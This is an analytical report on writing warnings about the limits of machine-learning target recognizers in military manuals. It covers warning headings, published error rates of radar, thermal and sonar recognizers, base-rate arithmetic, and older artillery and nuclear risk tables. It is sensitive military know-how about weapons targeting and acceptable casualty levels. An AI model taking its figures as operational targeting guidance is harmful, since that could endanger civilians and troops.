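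Engineering standards also limit the role of written notices. The Department of Defense's *Standard Practice for System Safety* (2000), the edition before 882E, ranks ways to deal with a hazard. Engineers should first try to eliminate it through design, then add safety devices, then devices that detect the danger and alert people, and only then turn to procedures and training. For catastrophic and critical hazards, they should avoid relying on a warning, caution or other written advisory alone. Under 882E, as Gill noted, no warning or caution can move a hazard into the "eliminated" row. So a WARNING about a recognizer that might cause deaths would at best supplement something built into the equipment, such as a display that stops showing labels in heavy rain.

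### Civilian signal words

Civilian manufacturers in the United States use headings that do distinguish levels of likelihood, though only two. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) publishes the standard for product labels, Z535.4-2023.

| Heading | U.S. military specifications | ANSI Z535.4 |
|---|---|---|
| DANGER | none in those described above | will result in death or serious injury |
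| WARNING | could result in injury or death | could result in death or serious injury |
| CAUTION | could result in damage to equipment | could result in minor or moderate injury |
| NOTE or NOTICE | needs emphasis | practices not related to physical injury |

A companion standard, Z535.6-2023, covers the printed material that comes with a product, including owner's manuals. ANSI added "risk" to the standard's defined terms in the 2023 edition.

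The two systems use the same words with different meanings. A soldier who has seen CAUTION on a stepladder at home may take it to mean a risk of minor injury, but in a naval maintenance manual it means that equipment could break.

DANGER means that harm "will" follow if the reader doesn't avoid the hazard, while WARNING means that it "could". This distinction adds some information, but it would not help much with a recognizer. If 1 percent of a recognizer's labels are wrong, any one label is very likely to be correct, so "could" is the right word for it. Over 500 labels, if the errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrong label is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 99 percent. "Will" would therefore be close to the truth for a battalion over a month, but badly misleading for a crew looking at a single box. "Could" also applies equally well to a recognizer that gets half its labels wrong.

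### Harm when the crew does everything right

Suppose a crew follows every step of its procedure, but the recognizer labels a bus as a tank and the crew destroys the bus. The definitions of WARNING refer to injury and death without restricting whose, so read literally they cover the passengers, and would also cover friendly troops. The definitions were probably written with the equipment's own users in mind, since *MIL-DTL-87268D* calls for protective devices for "personnel", but they don't exclude anyone else.

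The phrase "if not correctly followed" is a harder problem. *MIL-DTL-23618H(AS)* defines a WARNING by what happens when people deviate from a procedure, but this crew followed its procedure, and the deaths came from a software error. The flight manual wording is more flexible, because a crew could "observe" the condition that the road is full of civilian traffic, but the pilot would still need to know what to do about it.

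System safety engineers had a similar difficulty with their own terms. The 2000 edition of their standard defines a mishap as an "unplanned event or series of events" that results in death, injury or damage. It's unclear whether this includes the bus strike, which the crew planned without planning to kill anyone on a bus. Change 1 to MIL-STD-882E, issued in September 2023, dealt with part of this problem by adding the risk of civilian harm to the standard's aims (Hales, 2023, *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status*). Its definition of civilian harm covers civilian deaths and injuries, and damage to civilian objects, from military operations during hostilities, whether or not anyone broke a rule.

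However, the change had little to do with recognition. It came from a 2022 Pentagon action plan on civilian harm, which called for weapon features such as the ability to abort after launch and an adjustable explosive yield. These features limit damage after someone has chosen a target. The plan addressed target misidentification under a separate objective. Hales lists revisions to the foreword, the definitions and a paragraph on requirements, but none to the matrix.

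A manual writer can make the mislabeled bus fit the definition of WARNING by adding a step, such as confirming every label through the sight before firing, and warning that skipping it could kill someone. But the manual would then treat a software error as something the crew should have caught. If the sight let crews catch nine wrong labels in ten, the tenth would still lead to deaths even when the crew followed the procedure correctly, and the notice would give them nothing further to do.

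In smoke, the crew may not be able to confirm the recognizer's labels. The writer could forbid firing in smoke, but that would also stop the crew from firing when the label is correct. The writer could instead describe the error in a NOTE, without demanding any action, but then a hazard that kills people would have the lowest of the three headings.

Manuals also use marks other than WARNING, CAUTION and NOTE. Nuclear weapons manuals use a separate symbol to mark procedures that prevent accidental activation. In naval aviation maintenance manuals, "(QA)" after a step means that an inspector must observe or check the work before the technician goes on. A similar mark on the firing step could require a second crew member to look at the target. This would probably catch some careless mistakes, but it would help less with an object that everyone would mistake for a tank.

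Even the choice of heading depends on facts the recognizer can't supply. If it labels an enemy truck as an enemy tank, the crew may waste an expensive missile. That doesn't clearly count as injury or damage under the definitions, so a NOTE might be enough. If the truck is civilian, the same mistake calls for a WARNING. If the recognizer misses an enemy tank, the crew itself is in danger and needs to search the areas where the screen shows no box.

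### A draft warning

Consider an invented recognizer that sometimes confuses civilian cargo trucks with rocket launchers. In tests of version 7, it labeled 2 percent of the trucks as launchers in clear daylight and 9 percent in rain. It also labeled one launcher in five as a truck. The testers had no chance to try it in snow. A writer who put the four required elements in order might produce this:

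> WARNING: The recognizer can label a civilian cargo truck as a rocket launcher. Before firing, use the sight to confirm every "rocket launcher" label on the targeting display. Otherwise, civilians may die.

The hazard comes first, then the action, the place where the crew will meet the hazard, and the consequence. The sentence is fairly short and doesn't exaggerate. It would go before the firing step.

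But it leaves out most of what the testers learned. It uses "can" in place of both error rates, and omits the effect of rain, the version number, the threshold the testers used and the lack of tests in snow. The crew also doesn't learn that the recognizer makes the opposite mistake, showing a rocket launcher as a truck. Confirming every "rocket launcher" label can't reveal that mistake, so it would need a different action.

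None of the rules forbids numbers, so the writer could begin with "In rain, the recognizer labels 9 percent of civilian cargo trucks as rocket launchers". To be accurate, the notice would also have to give the recognizer's version and threshold, and the crew would still need the figure for daylight. All of this would have to fit in a notice that must be concise but also complete without sending the reader elsewhere. The crew also couldn't tell from the percentage alone how many false labels to expect, because that depends on the number of trucks. In rain, the recognizer would mislabel about 18 of 200 cargo trucks on a highway, but usually none on a road with two.

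A recognizer with ten classes can mistake each of them for any of the other nine, which makes 90 possible errors. No manual could print 90 warnings before one step. *MIL-DTL-87268D* allows a single combined warning when one type of danger has several sources, so a writer might write "The recognizer can mislabel vehicles. Confirm every label through the sight before firing." This warning no longer mentions trucks or launchers, and it is general enough to belong in the safety summary.

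### What the short notice does well

The draft still has advantages over a table of error rates. A crew can read it in a few seconds and knows the heading from other manuals. It also includes an instruction to confirm, which would still be right if the measured error rate were wrong, as would the ban on relying on the Apache's cockpit icons.

There is a good argument for keeping probability out of the heading as well. The risk matrix rates an improbable death Medium and a frequent but marginal injury Serious. If headings followed the matrix, the notice about the injury would rank above the one about the death, and someone in a hurry who read only the top grade could miss the deadly hazard. Grading by severity avoids this and spares the writer from estimating a probability that may not be well known.

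These advantages are greatest when the action is quick and safe. Putting on gloves takes a few seconds, but confirming a label may require a helicopter to stay in view of the enemy, and a crew that has just confirmed a hundred correct labels may reasonably wonder whether to do it again. That depends on how likely the next label is to be wrong, which the WARNING doesn't include. A NOTE directly below it could give the test results, because the rules allow notes to supply needed information that isn't a step. *MIL-DTL-87268D* limits such a note to "necessary specifics", so somebody would have to decide which of the recognizer's error rates a crew needs.

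## What are the limits of a learned recognizer like?

Testers have to measure a recognizer's error rates before anyone can decide which ones a crew needs, and a single recognizer can have many. For example, it may find most targets over a harbor but miss most over the neighboring town. Radar researchers have studied such differences for three decades, and recent tests with thermal cameras and sonar also show them.

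### Sensor, target and environment

Researchers usually sort operating conditions into three groups. Sensor conditions include the radar's frequency, the camera model and the viewing angle. Target conditions include the variant, the pose and the position of movable parts such as a turret. Environmental conditions include the background, the weather, and trees or walls that hide part of the target. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025) surveys work on synthetic aperture radar (SAR), which builds an image from echoes gathered along a flight path. It lists jamming and other outside interference separately, which makes sense because an enemy can choose when to jam.

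The groups help testers notice what they have left out, but the groups overlap. For example, when a helicopter climbs, its sensor's angle changes, which also exposes another side of the tank and puts different trees in the way.

The grouping goes back to MSTAR (Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition), an American research program of the 1990s. *MSTAR extended operating conditions* (Keydel, Lee and Moore, 1996) described the variations that the program's recognizers would have to handle, including vehicles seen from every side and from several heights, turned turrets, added equipment, partial cover, and differences between individual vehicles of one type.

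MSTAR's engineers were building recognizers that used physical models to predict what a target would look like and could adjust the prediction to a new scene. In 1996, Keydel and colleagues contrasted these with recognizers that compare each image with measured examples, which they called "constrained to those scenarios represented in the reference data base". Developers also build learned recognizers from examples. Training lets these recognizers handle some images unlike any they have processed before, but their main weakness is still the limited range of scenarios in their examples.

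The program's images stayed in use longer than its methods. They show ten military vehicles, mostly on grass and from nearly the same height. *ATRNet-STAR* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) estimates that more than half of the studies in the field still use them, and reports that networks now classify almost 99 percent of them correctly when training and test conditions are similar.

That figure is less impressive than it looks, because a high score may partly measure how well the software has learned the test site. According to *Automatic Target Recognition on Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery* (2020), an earlier survey, recognizers can score well on MSTAR images even with the target absent, because the ground around a vehicle reveals its type. *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (2026) describes the same problem in the newer images that Liu's team collected. A network still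 identified the vehicle correctly 63.3 percent of the time after the researchers removed the vehicle from the image. When they removed the background instead and tested in a new kind of scene, accuracy rose by 8 percentage points.

### Changing one condition at a time

Liu and colleagues, most of whom work at China's National University of Defense Technology, built their dataset to replace MSTAR. They flew a radar on a drone over 40 types of civilian vehicle in a city, a factory, woodland, sandstone and bare soil, and collected 194,324 images. They then tested how well ten networks sorted images into the 40 types. Most of the tests changed one condition between training and testing. One of the networks, SARATR-X, came from the team's own laboratory, which had pretrained it on radar images.

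| What changed between training and test | Best of the ten networks | SARATR-X |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random split of the images) | 96.4% | 96.4% |
| Radar frequency band | 89.2% | 89.2% |
| Polarization (orientation of the radio waves) | 84.6% | 84.6% |
| Depression angle, from 15° to between 30° and 60° | 43.1% | 39.9% |
| Scene, from sandstone and bare soil to city, factory and woodland | 33.6% | 19.5% |
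| Side of the vehicle, from one 60° sector to the rest | 29.0% | 26.4% |

A change of frequency lowered the score by a few points, while a change of scene or angle cut it by more than half. The middle column slightly overstates the performance a crew would get, since different networks came first in different rows and a crew would have only one of them. SARATR-X led under familiar conditions but came fifth in new scenes. In woodland it classified 2.7 percent of the images correctly, hardly better than picking one of the 40 types at random.

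Performance fell steadily as the depression angle, the angle at which the radar looks down, increased. A network called ConvNeXt, trained at 15 degrees, scored 63 percent at 30 degrees, 45 percent at 45 degrees and 21 percent at 60 degrees. An engineer could plot these scores as a curve, and a crew could work out the angle from its altitude and the distance to the target, much as it uses an ordinary envelope. Scenes can't be plotted this way because they have no comparable scale.

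These tests are deliberately hard. The networks in the scene test had trained only on sandstone and bare soil, whereas an army that expected to fight in woodland would include woodland in the training images. The scores therefore show the effect of leaving a condition out of training, and don't predict how a fielded recognizer would perform. Telling 40 similar civilian vehicles apart is also harder than telling a tank from a truck. But every image in the classification tests contained a vehicle, so the accuracy scores don't account for false declarations on empty ground.

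### Thermal cameras and sonar

At the German Aerospace Center, Lenhard, Kels and Koch (2026), in *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?*, tested software that finds small drones in thermal video. They didn't report a false-declaration rate as such. That would require a count of non-targets, and a picture of a city doesn't contain a definite number of things that aren't drones. They gave the share of declarations that were wrong instead. For the network they analyzed most closely, the results by background were:

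| Background | Detection rate | Share of declarations that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Water | 88% | 1.3% |
| Sky | 78% | 3.3% |
| Mountains | 49% | 2.0% |
| Jungle | 42% | 0.9% |
| Buildings | 36% | 11.1% |
| Urban areas | 32% | 2.4% |

An operator would find that almost every box contained a drone, both over water and over urban areas. But over urban areas the software was missing two drones in three, and nothing on the screen would show this. A crew can learn about false declarations from experience with the boxes, but it may never learn about the misses unless someone tells it.

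Scenes with buildings remained difficult even though they made up 43 percent of the training frames, so adding training images of a difficult background doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Detection also varied within a category. In the mountain sequences, the software found drones more reliably against open sky than against forested slopes, so even an entry like "mountains, 49 percent" would mislead a crew looking at either one.

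The detection rate also varied with temperature, from 62 percent when the drone stood out from its surroundings to 35 percent during thermal crossover, when the two have similar temperatures. In one video from another collection, the camera adjusted its contrast automatically and the software lost a drone that was still plainly visible. A crew would have trouble anticipating such a limit because it comes from the camera's settings, not the scene.

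In *RGB-to-IR image translation for infrared vehicle detection in unseen UAV domains*, Eker, Fokkinga and colleagues (2026) at the Dutch research organization TNO tested a vehicle detector on thermal images taken from drones. Its score, out of 100, falls with missed vehicles, false boxes and badly placed boxes. The detector scored 63.3 on new images from collections it had trained on, 50.8 on a similar collection it had not trained on, and 25.6 on one whose drones flew at only 5 to 20 meters. Most of the training images came from 80 meters or higher.

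Retraining with real thermal images from the two new collections raised the scores on those collections to 67.5 and 52.3. The score on the familiar images rose only from 63.3 to 63.8. The team also tried artificial thermal images, but one generator sometimes shifted the vehicles so that they no longer matched their labels. Retraining with that generator's images lowered the scores on the new collections to 46.3 and 21.1, while the score on the familiar images fell by at most 0.4. A developer who checked only the familiar images could barely have told the large improvement from the damage.

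Sonar recognizers search images of the seabed for objects such as mines, but much of what they examine is harmless. *LoRA Enhanced Contrastive Learning with SAS Vision Transformers* (2026) describes boulders, outcrops and sediment whose bright echoes and shadows resemble those of man-made objects. The survey *Sonar Image Datasets* (2025) lists marine debris and stray echoes among the causes of frequent false alarms.

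In *Improved Automatic Target Recognition in Synthetic Aperture Sonar Imagery*, Moore, Hurt and Malof (2026) used sonar images from three locations and tested each network on a location left out of its training. Every network in their main comparison classified its training images almost perfectly. On the new seabed, average precision (a summary of how well the software ranks targets above clutter) ranged from 55 to 90 out of 100, depending on the network. The near-perfect training results therefore did not indicate which network would do well somewhere new.

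### When confidence stays high

Crews would need fewer warnings if a recognizer's confidence scores fell whenever it became unreliable, because doubtful detections would then drop below the threshold and disappear, or the display could mark them.

This works if the recognizer is calibrated, meaning its scores match its real chance of being right. But developers usually check calibration under the training conditions, and *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026) warns that it often fails under other conditions. Scores can then be too high or too low, and the error can vary with the object's class and size.

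Zang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments*, tested this with data from a coastal radar in Shandong, China. Over three days in November 2022, the radar recorded 71 groups of echoes from buoys and passing cargo ships, in seas from nearly calm to rough. The researchers added a simulated target, trained eight detectors, each on a single group, and ran each detector on the other 70. They compared the true error rate with the one implied by the detector's average confidence. An average of 0.9, for example, implies that 10 percent of the answers are wrong.

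Confidence fell much more slowly than accuracy. The error-rate estimates were worst where the detectors made the most mistakes, which is where a warning would be most useful. When the team gave equal weight to each band of true error rates, so that the many easy cases didn't dominate the average, the estimates were off by an average of 32 percentage points. With five classes instead of two, they were off by 38.

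Clouds can have a similar effect on satellite images. *Lean Learning Beyond Clouds* (2026) compared networks that combine optical and radar images to label every pixel, and found most of them overconfident in cloudy areas. The paper's own network stayed close to calibrated, so overconfidence isn't inevitable. However, labeling pixels is a different task from recognizing targets.

Zang and colleagues also had a better way to estimate errors without knowing the right answers. Their method compares the mix of classes in the detector's recent output with the mix in its training data, and measures how much probability would have to move between classes to make the two agree. The best version was off by 2 percentage points with two classes and 6 with five. But because the training mix is the baseline, the method might count a real change in the mix of targets, such as a fishing fleet sailing into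 view, as errors. Two of the radar's targets were fixed buoys, so the experiment may not have tested this much.

Another approach is to estimate how the detector is working in current conditions. *Detector Operating Behavior Inference via Data-Space Sampling* (2026) points out that a threshold doesn't show what balance of errors it produces in those conditions. In a small trial, the proposed software estimated that balance from a single image, and the thresholds it chose were as good as those from a lookup table that had been given the correct condition. A page of error rates in a manual would also be a lookup table, but the crew would have to identify the condition themselves.

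### The same recognizer on two roads

The change in base rate between an armored column and a highway full of civilians is what *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) calls a label shift. Its effect on predictive value is easy to calculate.

A notional recognizer has a detection rate of 90 percent and a false-declaration rate of 5 percent. On the first road it examines 1,000 vehicles, of which 500 are targets. It declares 450 of the targets and 25 of the other vehicles, so about 95 percent of its 475 declarations are right.

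On the second road only 20 of the 1,000 vehicles are targets. The recognizer declares 18 of them, along with 49 of the other 980 vehicles. Now only 18 of its 67 declarations are right, or about 27 percent. If D is the detection rate, F the false-declaration rate and b the base rate, the formula is:

predictive value = (D × b) / (D × b + F × (1 − b))

A better detection rate would hardly help on the second road. Even if the recognizer found all 20 targets, the predictive value would rise only to 29 percent, because the 49 false declarations would remain. To make 95 percent of the declarations on that road correct, the developers would have to cut the false-declaration rate from 5 percent to about 0.1 percent.

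The absence of a box is more reliable on the second road than on the first. On the first road, the recognizer leaves 525 vehicles unmarked, and 50 of them, almost one in ten, are targets. On the second, only 2 of 933 unmarked vehicles are targets. A crew should therefore be more suspicious of unmarked vehicles on the first road and of boxes on the second.

In the sonar tests, Moore and colleagues rebalanced their images so that each location had about 30 pieces of clutter for every 7 targets. Their validation set, which they used to monitor training, had 159 pieces of clutter per target. At the notional recognizer's rates, about 81 percent of declarations would be right in the first mix and 10 percent in the second. Rebalancing is a reasonable way to compare networks, but a reader who took the resulting precision as a forecast for a real search could be badly wrong.

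A crew also rarely knows the base rate exactly. If somewhere between 1 and 5 percent of the vehicles on a road are targets, the notional recognizer's predictive value is between 15 and 49 percent. An officer might consider that range too wide to act on, even if testers had measured both its rates perfectly.

The false-declaration rate can also shift with the traffic, because it is an average over different kinds of non-target. Suppose the recognizer declares 21 percent of trucks and 1 percent of cars to be targets. If a fifth of the non-targets in the test were trucks, the testers would have measured a rate of 5 percent. On a freight route where three-fifths of the non-targets are trucks, the rate would be 13 percent. The formula would still hold, but it would need the new rate.

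### How many trials a limit needs

After 60 trials without an error, testers can say with 95 percent confidence only that a recognizer's true error rate is no more than about 5 percent. If the rate were 5 percent, the chance of 60 trials in a row without an error would be 0.95⁶⁰, or a little under 5 percent. For other numbers of error-free trials, the upper limit at the same confidence level is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials.

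Showing that an error rate is below 1 percent takes 299 trials without an error. The notional recognizer needed a false-declaration rate of about 0.1 percent to be trustworthy on the second road. Showing that would mean testing the recognizer on almost 3,000 non-targets without a false declaration, and on more if it made even one.

These figures assume that the trials are independent. Sixty frames of one truck from one pass are closer to a single trial, because whatever caused an error in the first frame is probably still there in the next. Lenhard and colleagues based their table of backgrounds on 70,214 test frames, but these came from only 60 video sequences. For some purposes the test was therefore much smaller than the frame count suggests, particularly after the team divided the sequences among six backgrounds.

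Sixty trials cover only one set of conditions. If testers pick five factors, such as range, weather, background, target variant and time of day, and give each four levels, there are 4⁵, or 1,024, combinations. Sixty trials of each combination would come to 61,440 trials, or about six weeks of testing day and night at one trial a minute.

All of this would apply to only one model version. Testers could replay their recordings through the next version, which is much cheaper than flying again, but that wouldn't cover conditions they hadn't recorded. If developers also used those recordings to decide what to change, the results would gradually come to overstate how well the recognizer performs.

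### How far statistical models reduce the burden

With a statistical model, testers don't have to study each of the 1,024 combinations separately. A trial in rain over a forest can add to what they know about rain everywhere and about forests in all weather. A common choice is logistic regression, where, in its simplest form, each condition multiplies the odds of an error by a fixed amount.

For example, suppose a recognizer is wrong 2 percent of the time in clear weather over open ground. If rain triples the odds of an error and forest quadruples them, the model predicts errors of about 6 percent in rain, 8 percent over forest and 20 percent in rain over forest. The model gives the last figure without any tests in rain over forest, but the figure is right only if rain multiplies the odds of an error by the same amount there as over open ground. If wet leaves and a wet tank look alike to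 a thermal camera, the true rate could be far higher.

How much testing the model saves depends on how many such interactions the testers allow for:

| Assumption about the five factors | Numbers to estimate |
|---|---|
| Each factor has its own effect and none interact | 16 |
| Any two factors can interact | 106 |
| All combinations can behave differently | 1,024 |

With the first assumption, testers can choose 16 combinations so that every level of each factor is paired with every level of every other factor exactly once. Sixty trials of each would total 960 instead of 61,440. But the testers couldn't separate a factor's effect from the interactions they had assumed were absent with so few combinations. To estimate the interactions between pairs of factors, they would need at least 106 different combinations, or 6,360 trials at 60 each. They could run fewer trials per combination, since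 the model pools the results, but the estimates would be less certain.

Either plan is a large saving, but its safety depends on how strongly real conditions interact, and the public tests provide little evidence about that. Liu and colleagues deliberately changed one condition at a time, so their accuracy scores don't show what happens when the scene and the angle change together. Lenhard's team found more misses during thermal crossover and against busy, moving backgrounds, but couldn't fully separate those effects from each other or from the effects of the drones' size and surroundings.

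Models can also fill gaps along a numerical scale. ConvNeXt's scores at 30, 45 and 60 degrees fall steadily enough that an estimate for 50 degrees would probably be close. Estimates are less reliable on other scales. In the test that changed the side of the vehicle, an older network called VGG16 trained on views from 0 to 60 degrees around the vehicle. It scored 20.7 percent between 60 and 120 degrees and 17.6 percent between 180 and 240 degrees. A straight line between those scores would give about 19 percent for 120 to 180 degrees, but the real score was 8.2 percent. The score probably rises again after 180 degrees because vehicles look similar from opposite directions. An engineer could build that similarity into the model, but would have to anticipate it.

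No statistical model can make up for a condition that is entirely missing from the data. The radar team flew mostly at night, in light wind and without rain or snow. Weather affects radar less than it affects cameras, but the images still can't show how wet ground or snow cover would change the scores.

### What a document would have to convey

A document that described a learned recognizer's limits accurately would need to convey six properties, whether or not it gave them as numbers:

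- **Dependence on conditions.** The document needs separate detection and false-declaration rates wherever they differ enough to change what a crew should do. It must also describe each condition in terms the crew can check from the cockpit.
- **Interaction between conditions.** Readers will combine separate figures for rain and forest in their heads, so they need to know when the combination is much worse than the two figures suggest.
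- **Dependence on the base rate.** The writer can't print one predictive value, because the mix of objects varies from mission to mission. The crew needs a way to get from its own estimate of the mix to the share of boxes it should expect to be right.
- **Uncertainty from limited tests.** "No errors in 60 trials" and "no errors in 3,000 trials" support very different decisions, and a bare "0 percent" would hide the difference.
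- **Untested conditions.** If nobody has tested the recognizer in snow, the document has to say so, or readers may take silence as approval.
- **Change with the model version.** Every figure belongs to one version and one threshold. The crew must be able to match the document to the version on board, and retraining can make the recognizer worse in some places even if its overall score hasn't moved.

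## Which probabilities do military manuals already print?

American soldiers have used printed probabilities for decades. Infantry handbooks give the chance that supporting fire will disable a friendly soldier, artillery tables show how widely shells scatter, and Cold War nuclear manuals graded the danger to American troops by the expected percentage of casualties. Whether manuals could also include a recognizer's error rates depends on what makes these figures usable.

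### Risk-estimate distances

Infantry sometimes call for mortar or artillery fire on an enemy so close that the fragments could hit them too. A risk-estimate distance is how far they must be from the target for that risk to fall to a stated level. An older edition of the *Ranger Handbook*, a U.S. Army guide to small-unit tactics, prints distances for two levels of risk, 10 percent and 0.1 percent. The distances depend on the weapon and on how far away it is firing from, as a share of its maximum range. Three of the weapons, with distances in meters, are:

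| Weapon | 10% risk, firing from 1/3 of maximum range | 10% risk, from maximum range | 0.1% risk, from 1/3 of maximum range | 0.1% risk, from maximum range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60-mm mortar | 60 | 65 | 100 | 175 |
| 120-mm mortar | 100 | 100 | 150 | 400 |
| 155-mm howitzer | 100 | 125 | 200 | 450 |

The percentages are probabilities of incapacitation, meaning that a soldier becomes physically unable to function in an assault within five minutes of the attack. At the 0.1 percent distance, the chance of this is no more than one in a thousand. The figure excludes lighter wounds and wounds that disable someone an hour later. It applies to a soldier lying prone in winter clothing and a helmet, so someone standing in a summer uniform would presumably be in more danger at the same distance.

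Suppose a platoon is 300 meters from an enemy trench, and the only howitzers available are firing from their maximum range. The platoon is well outside the 10 percent distance of 125 meters but inside the 0.1 percent distance of 450 meters. Its commander can pull back, ask for 60-mm mortars instead, or accept a risk between the two levels. Under the handbook, the maneuver commander, who leads the troops on the ground, makes this decision and relies heavily on the advice of a fire support officer. They can compare a distance on the map with a distance in the table without calculating a probability.

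Under the WARNING that accompanies the table, commanders may use its distances to judge acceptable risk only in combat. In training, they must use separate minimum safe distances, because an exercise doesn't justify the same risk as stopping an attack. Most warnings in technical manuals concern physical hazards, such as hot ducts, but this one restricts the use of a number. A writer could put a similar WARNING above a recognizer's error rates, restricting their use to one model version and the test conditions.

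American tables of the 1990s for aircraft bombs and missiles listed further assumptions, including that the aircraft attacked parallel to the front line and that every weapon worked. Any departure from these would increase the distances. A footnote limited the Maverick missile figures to four models, because two others had a larger warhead and nobody had distances for them yet. A ground commander who wanted a strike inside the 0.1 percent distance had to accept the risk by passing his or her initials to the aircraft's controller. The format therefore already had ways to tie a figure to a version, mark missing data and record who took responsibility.

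These tables are old, and the current ones are harder to find. ALSSA's *JFIRE* (2023), the American services' shared guide to using firepower near friendly forces, has restricted distribution. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Close Air Support* (2014) is public, but its table of contents lists no appendix on risk-estimate distances, although an earlier edition had one. The older tables are good evidence of the format, but the distances may have changed.

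### Firing tables and probable error

A firing table lists how high to raise a gun's barrel to reach each range under standard conditions, such as still air and a propellant temperature of 70 degrees Fahrenheit, along with corrections for other conditions. Even if the crew applies every correction, shells fired with identical settings don't land in the same place, so the table also lists the probable error, which is the distance from the average point of impact within which half of the shells land.

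The U.S. Army and Marine Corps' *Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for Field Artillery Manual Cannon Gunnery* (1996) explains this with a 155-mm howitzer firing one particular charge at a target 6,000 meters away. The probable error in range is 15 meters:

| Distance short of or beyond the average | Share of shells within it |
|---|---|
| 15 m | 50% |
| 30 m | 82% |
| 45 m | 96% |
| 60 m | 100% |

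The last figure is rounded. On a bell curve, four probable errors cover 99.3 percent of the shells, so about 7 in 1,000 would land farther away. The manual also leaves "erratic rounds" out of the rectangle that is meant to contain all the shells. Such rounding does little harm when gunners expect some scatter, but in a recognizer's table it could make a rare error look impossible.

Gunners can convert the probable error into a change in barrel elevation called the "fork," which moves the average point of impact by four probable errors. In the same example, the fork is 4 mils, or about a quarter of a degree, and moves the average by 60 meters. If the average shell would only just clear a ridge, about half of the shells would hit it, but raising the barrel by one fork should let nearly all of them clear it. The artillery uses the fork when calculating the lowest elevation at which a battery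 can fire safely.

*The Production of Firing Tables for Cannon Artillery* (Dickinson, 1967) describes how the Firing Tables Branch of the Ballistic Research Laboratories, at Aberdeen Proving Ground in Maryland, computed the tables. Each new combination of gun and ammunition needed its own table. The test program for a 105-mm howitzer called for firing 840 shells, 120 with each of seven propellant charges, at various elevations, propellant temperatures and shell weights. The branch then used simplified equations of motion to compute about 200,000 trajectories. The equations matched where the shell landed, though not its whole path, and needed about 20 hours of computer time instead of 10,000.

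The 840 shells were enough because an engineer who knows how air slows a shell can use physics to calculate where it will land at untested elevations. No comparable equation predicts a recognizer's errors in untested conditions.

The errors in gunnery also combine in a known way. In simplified form, the formula for the probable error in range is:

E² = E<sub>v</sub>² + E<sub>c</sub>² + E<sub>a</sub>²

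E is the total error in range. The other terms are the errors caused by small variations in the shell's muzzle velocity, in how well it overcomes air resistance, and in the angle at which it leaves the barrel. If these contributed 10, 10 and 5 meters, the total would be 15 meters. The formula works because the sources of error are largely independent of each other. A recognizer's errors in rain and over forest may not be independent, so combining them this way would give a precise but unjustified total.

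### How gunners misread their tables

Despite all this, trained gunners misunderstood the probable error. Lebegern (1973), in *On the Misuse of Field Artillery Firing Tables*, called it probably the "most misunderstood and misused quantity" in the tables, because almost everyone who used them thought they understood it. The probable error measures only how closely shells land to each other, not how far their average is from the target, yet many people quoted it as the accuracy of the gun.

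The printed figures also came from unusually careful tests. At the proving ground, professional gunners weighed every shell, kept the propellant at a constant temperature, used better aiming devices than the gun's own, and stopped firing if the wind was too strong. An ordinary artillery unit could do few of these things. It also had to find its target, usually with an observer who watched the bursts and sent back corrections, and finding the target added much more error than the scatter did.

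For a 155-mm howitzer whose crew adjusted its fire this way, Lebegern gave these probable errors:

| Range | Scatter around the average | Average's distance from the target | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 m | 10 m | 43 m | 44 m |
| 6,000 m | 19 m | 47 m | 51 m |
| 10,000 m | 29 m | 51 m | 59 m |
| 14,000 m | 42 m | 57 m | 71 m |

The Army's training tests contained the same mistake. To pass, a unit had to put its shells from several missions into a box eight probable errors long. The Army used the figure for scatter, so at 6,000 meters the box was 152 meters long instead of 408. If the misses followed a bell curve, a unit that performed as expected would get only about two-thirds of its shells within the length of the box. Lebegern thought this explained why some units failed.

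This is a serious warning for anyone who wants to print a recognizer's error rates. The probable error was a real measurement, and the Army taught its gunners how to use it, but users still took a result from controlled tests as a forecast for the field. They could easily make the same mistake with a detection rate measured on familiar images. Printing the figure for realistic use next to the test figure, as Lebegern did, would help, but somebody would first have to measure how the recognizer performs in realistic use.

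### The nuclear manuals' degrees of risk

A nuclear weapon can harm friendly troops several kilometers from its target, so Cold War staff officers also needed a table of distances. The *Staff Officers' Field Manual Nuclear Weapons Employment Doctrine and Procedures* (Departments of the Army and the Navy, 1968) named three degrees of risk and gave a rule for each. Commanders could accept a negligible risk in all cases and a moderate risk in close support, for example to halt an enemy attack. They were to accept an emergency risk only when it was absolutely necessary to gain a significant military advantage.

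A companion volume, the Departments of the Army and the Navy's *Staff Officers Field Manual Nuclear Weapons Employment Effects Data* (1977), attached percentages to the names:

| Degree of risk | Share of troops affected | Radiation dose for troops not exposed before |
|---|---|---|
| Negligible | 1% casualties or 2.5% nuisance effects | 50 rad |
| Moderate | 2.5% casualties or 5% nuisance effects | 70 rad |
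| Emergency | 5% casualties | 150 rad |

Nuisance effects, such as vomiting, make soldiers less effective without making them casualties. The volume uses weapons and data invented for training, because the real figures were classified, but it explains how analysts converted a percentage into a distance. They worked out how far from the explosion the blast, heat and radiation would each reach the chosen level, and took the largest distance. Then they added a buffer in case the weapon missed toward friendly troops. The buffer was generally 3.5 probable errors, which on a bell curve gives about 99 percent assurance that the miss won't be larger. The officer who used the table saw only the sum, called the minimum safe distance.

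To look it up, the officer needed the weapon, its range to the target, the degree of risk and the condition of the troops. An example from 1968 has a rocket with a target 24,600 meters away. The officer rounds this to 25,000, since the instructions forbid interpolation, and finds these distances in meters:

| Condition of friendly troops | Negligible risk | Emergency risk |
|---|---|---|
| No warning, in the open | 5,300 | 4,400 |
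| Warned, lying in the open with skin covered | 3,300 | 3,000 |
| Warned, in closed tanks or covered foxholes | 2,900 | 2,400 |

The table has no row for troops who are under cover but have had no warning. Where the user couldn't observe a condition, the writers assumed the worse one. Troops without a warning might have foxholes, but nobody could be sure they would be in them, so the analyst had to treat them as exposed.

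The names also caused a problem because their definitions changed. In 1968, "negligible" meant a dose below 5 rad, but by 1977 it meant 50 rad. An officer who had learned the word from the older manual could have accepted ten times the dose without noticing, because the tables of distances give the name of the degree but not its definition. If a manual described a recognizer as "reliable" in daylight, a new edition could likewise change the meaning without readers noticing.

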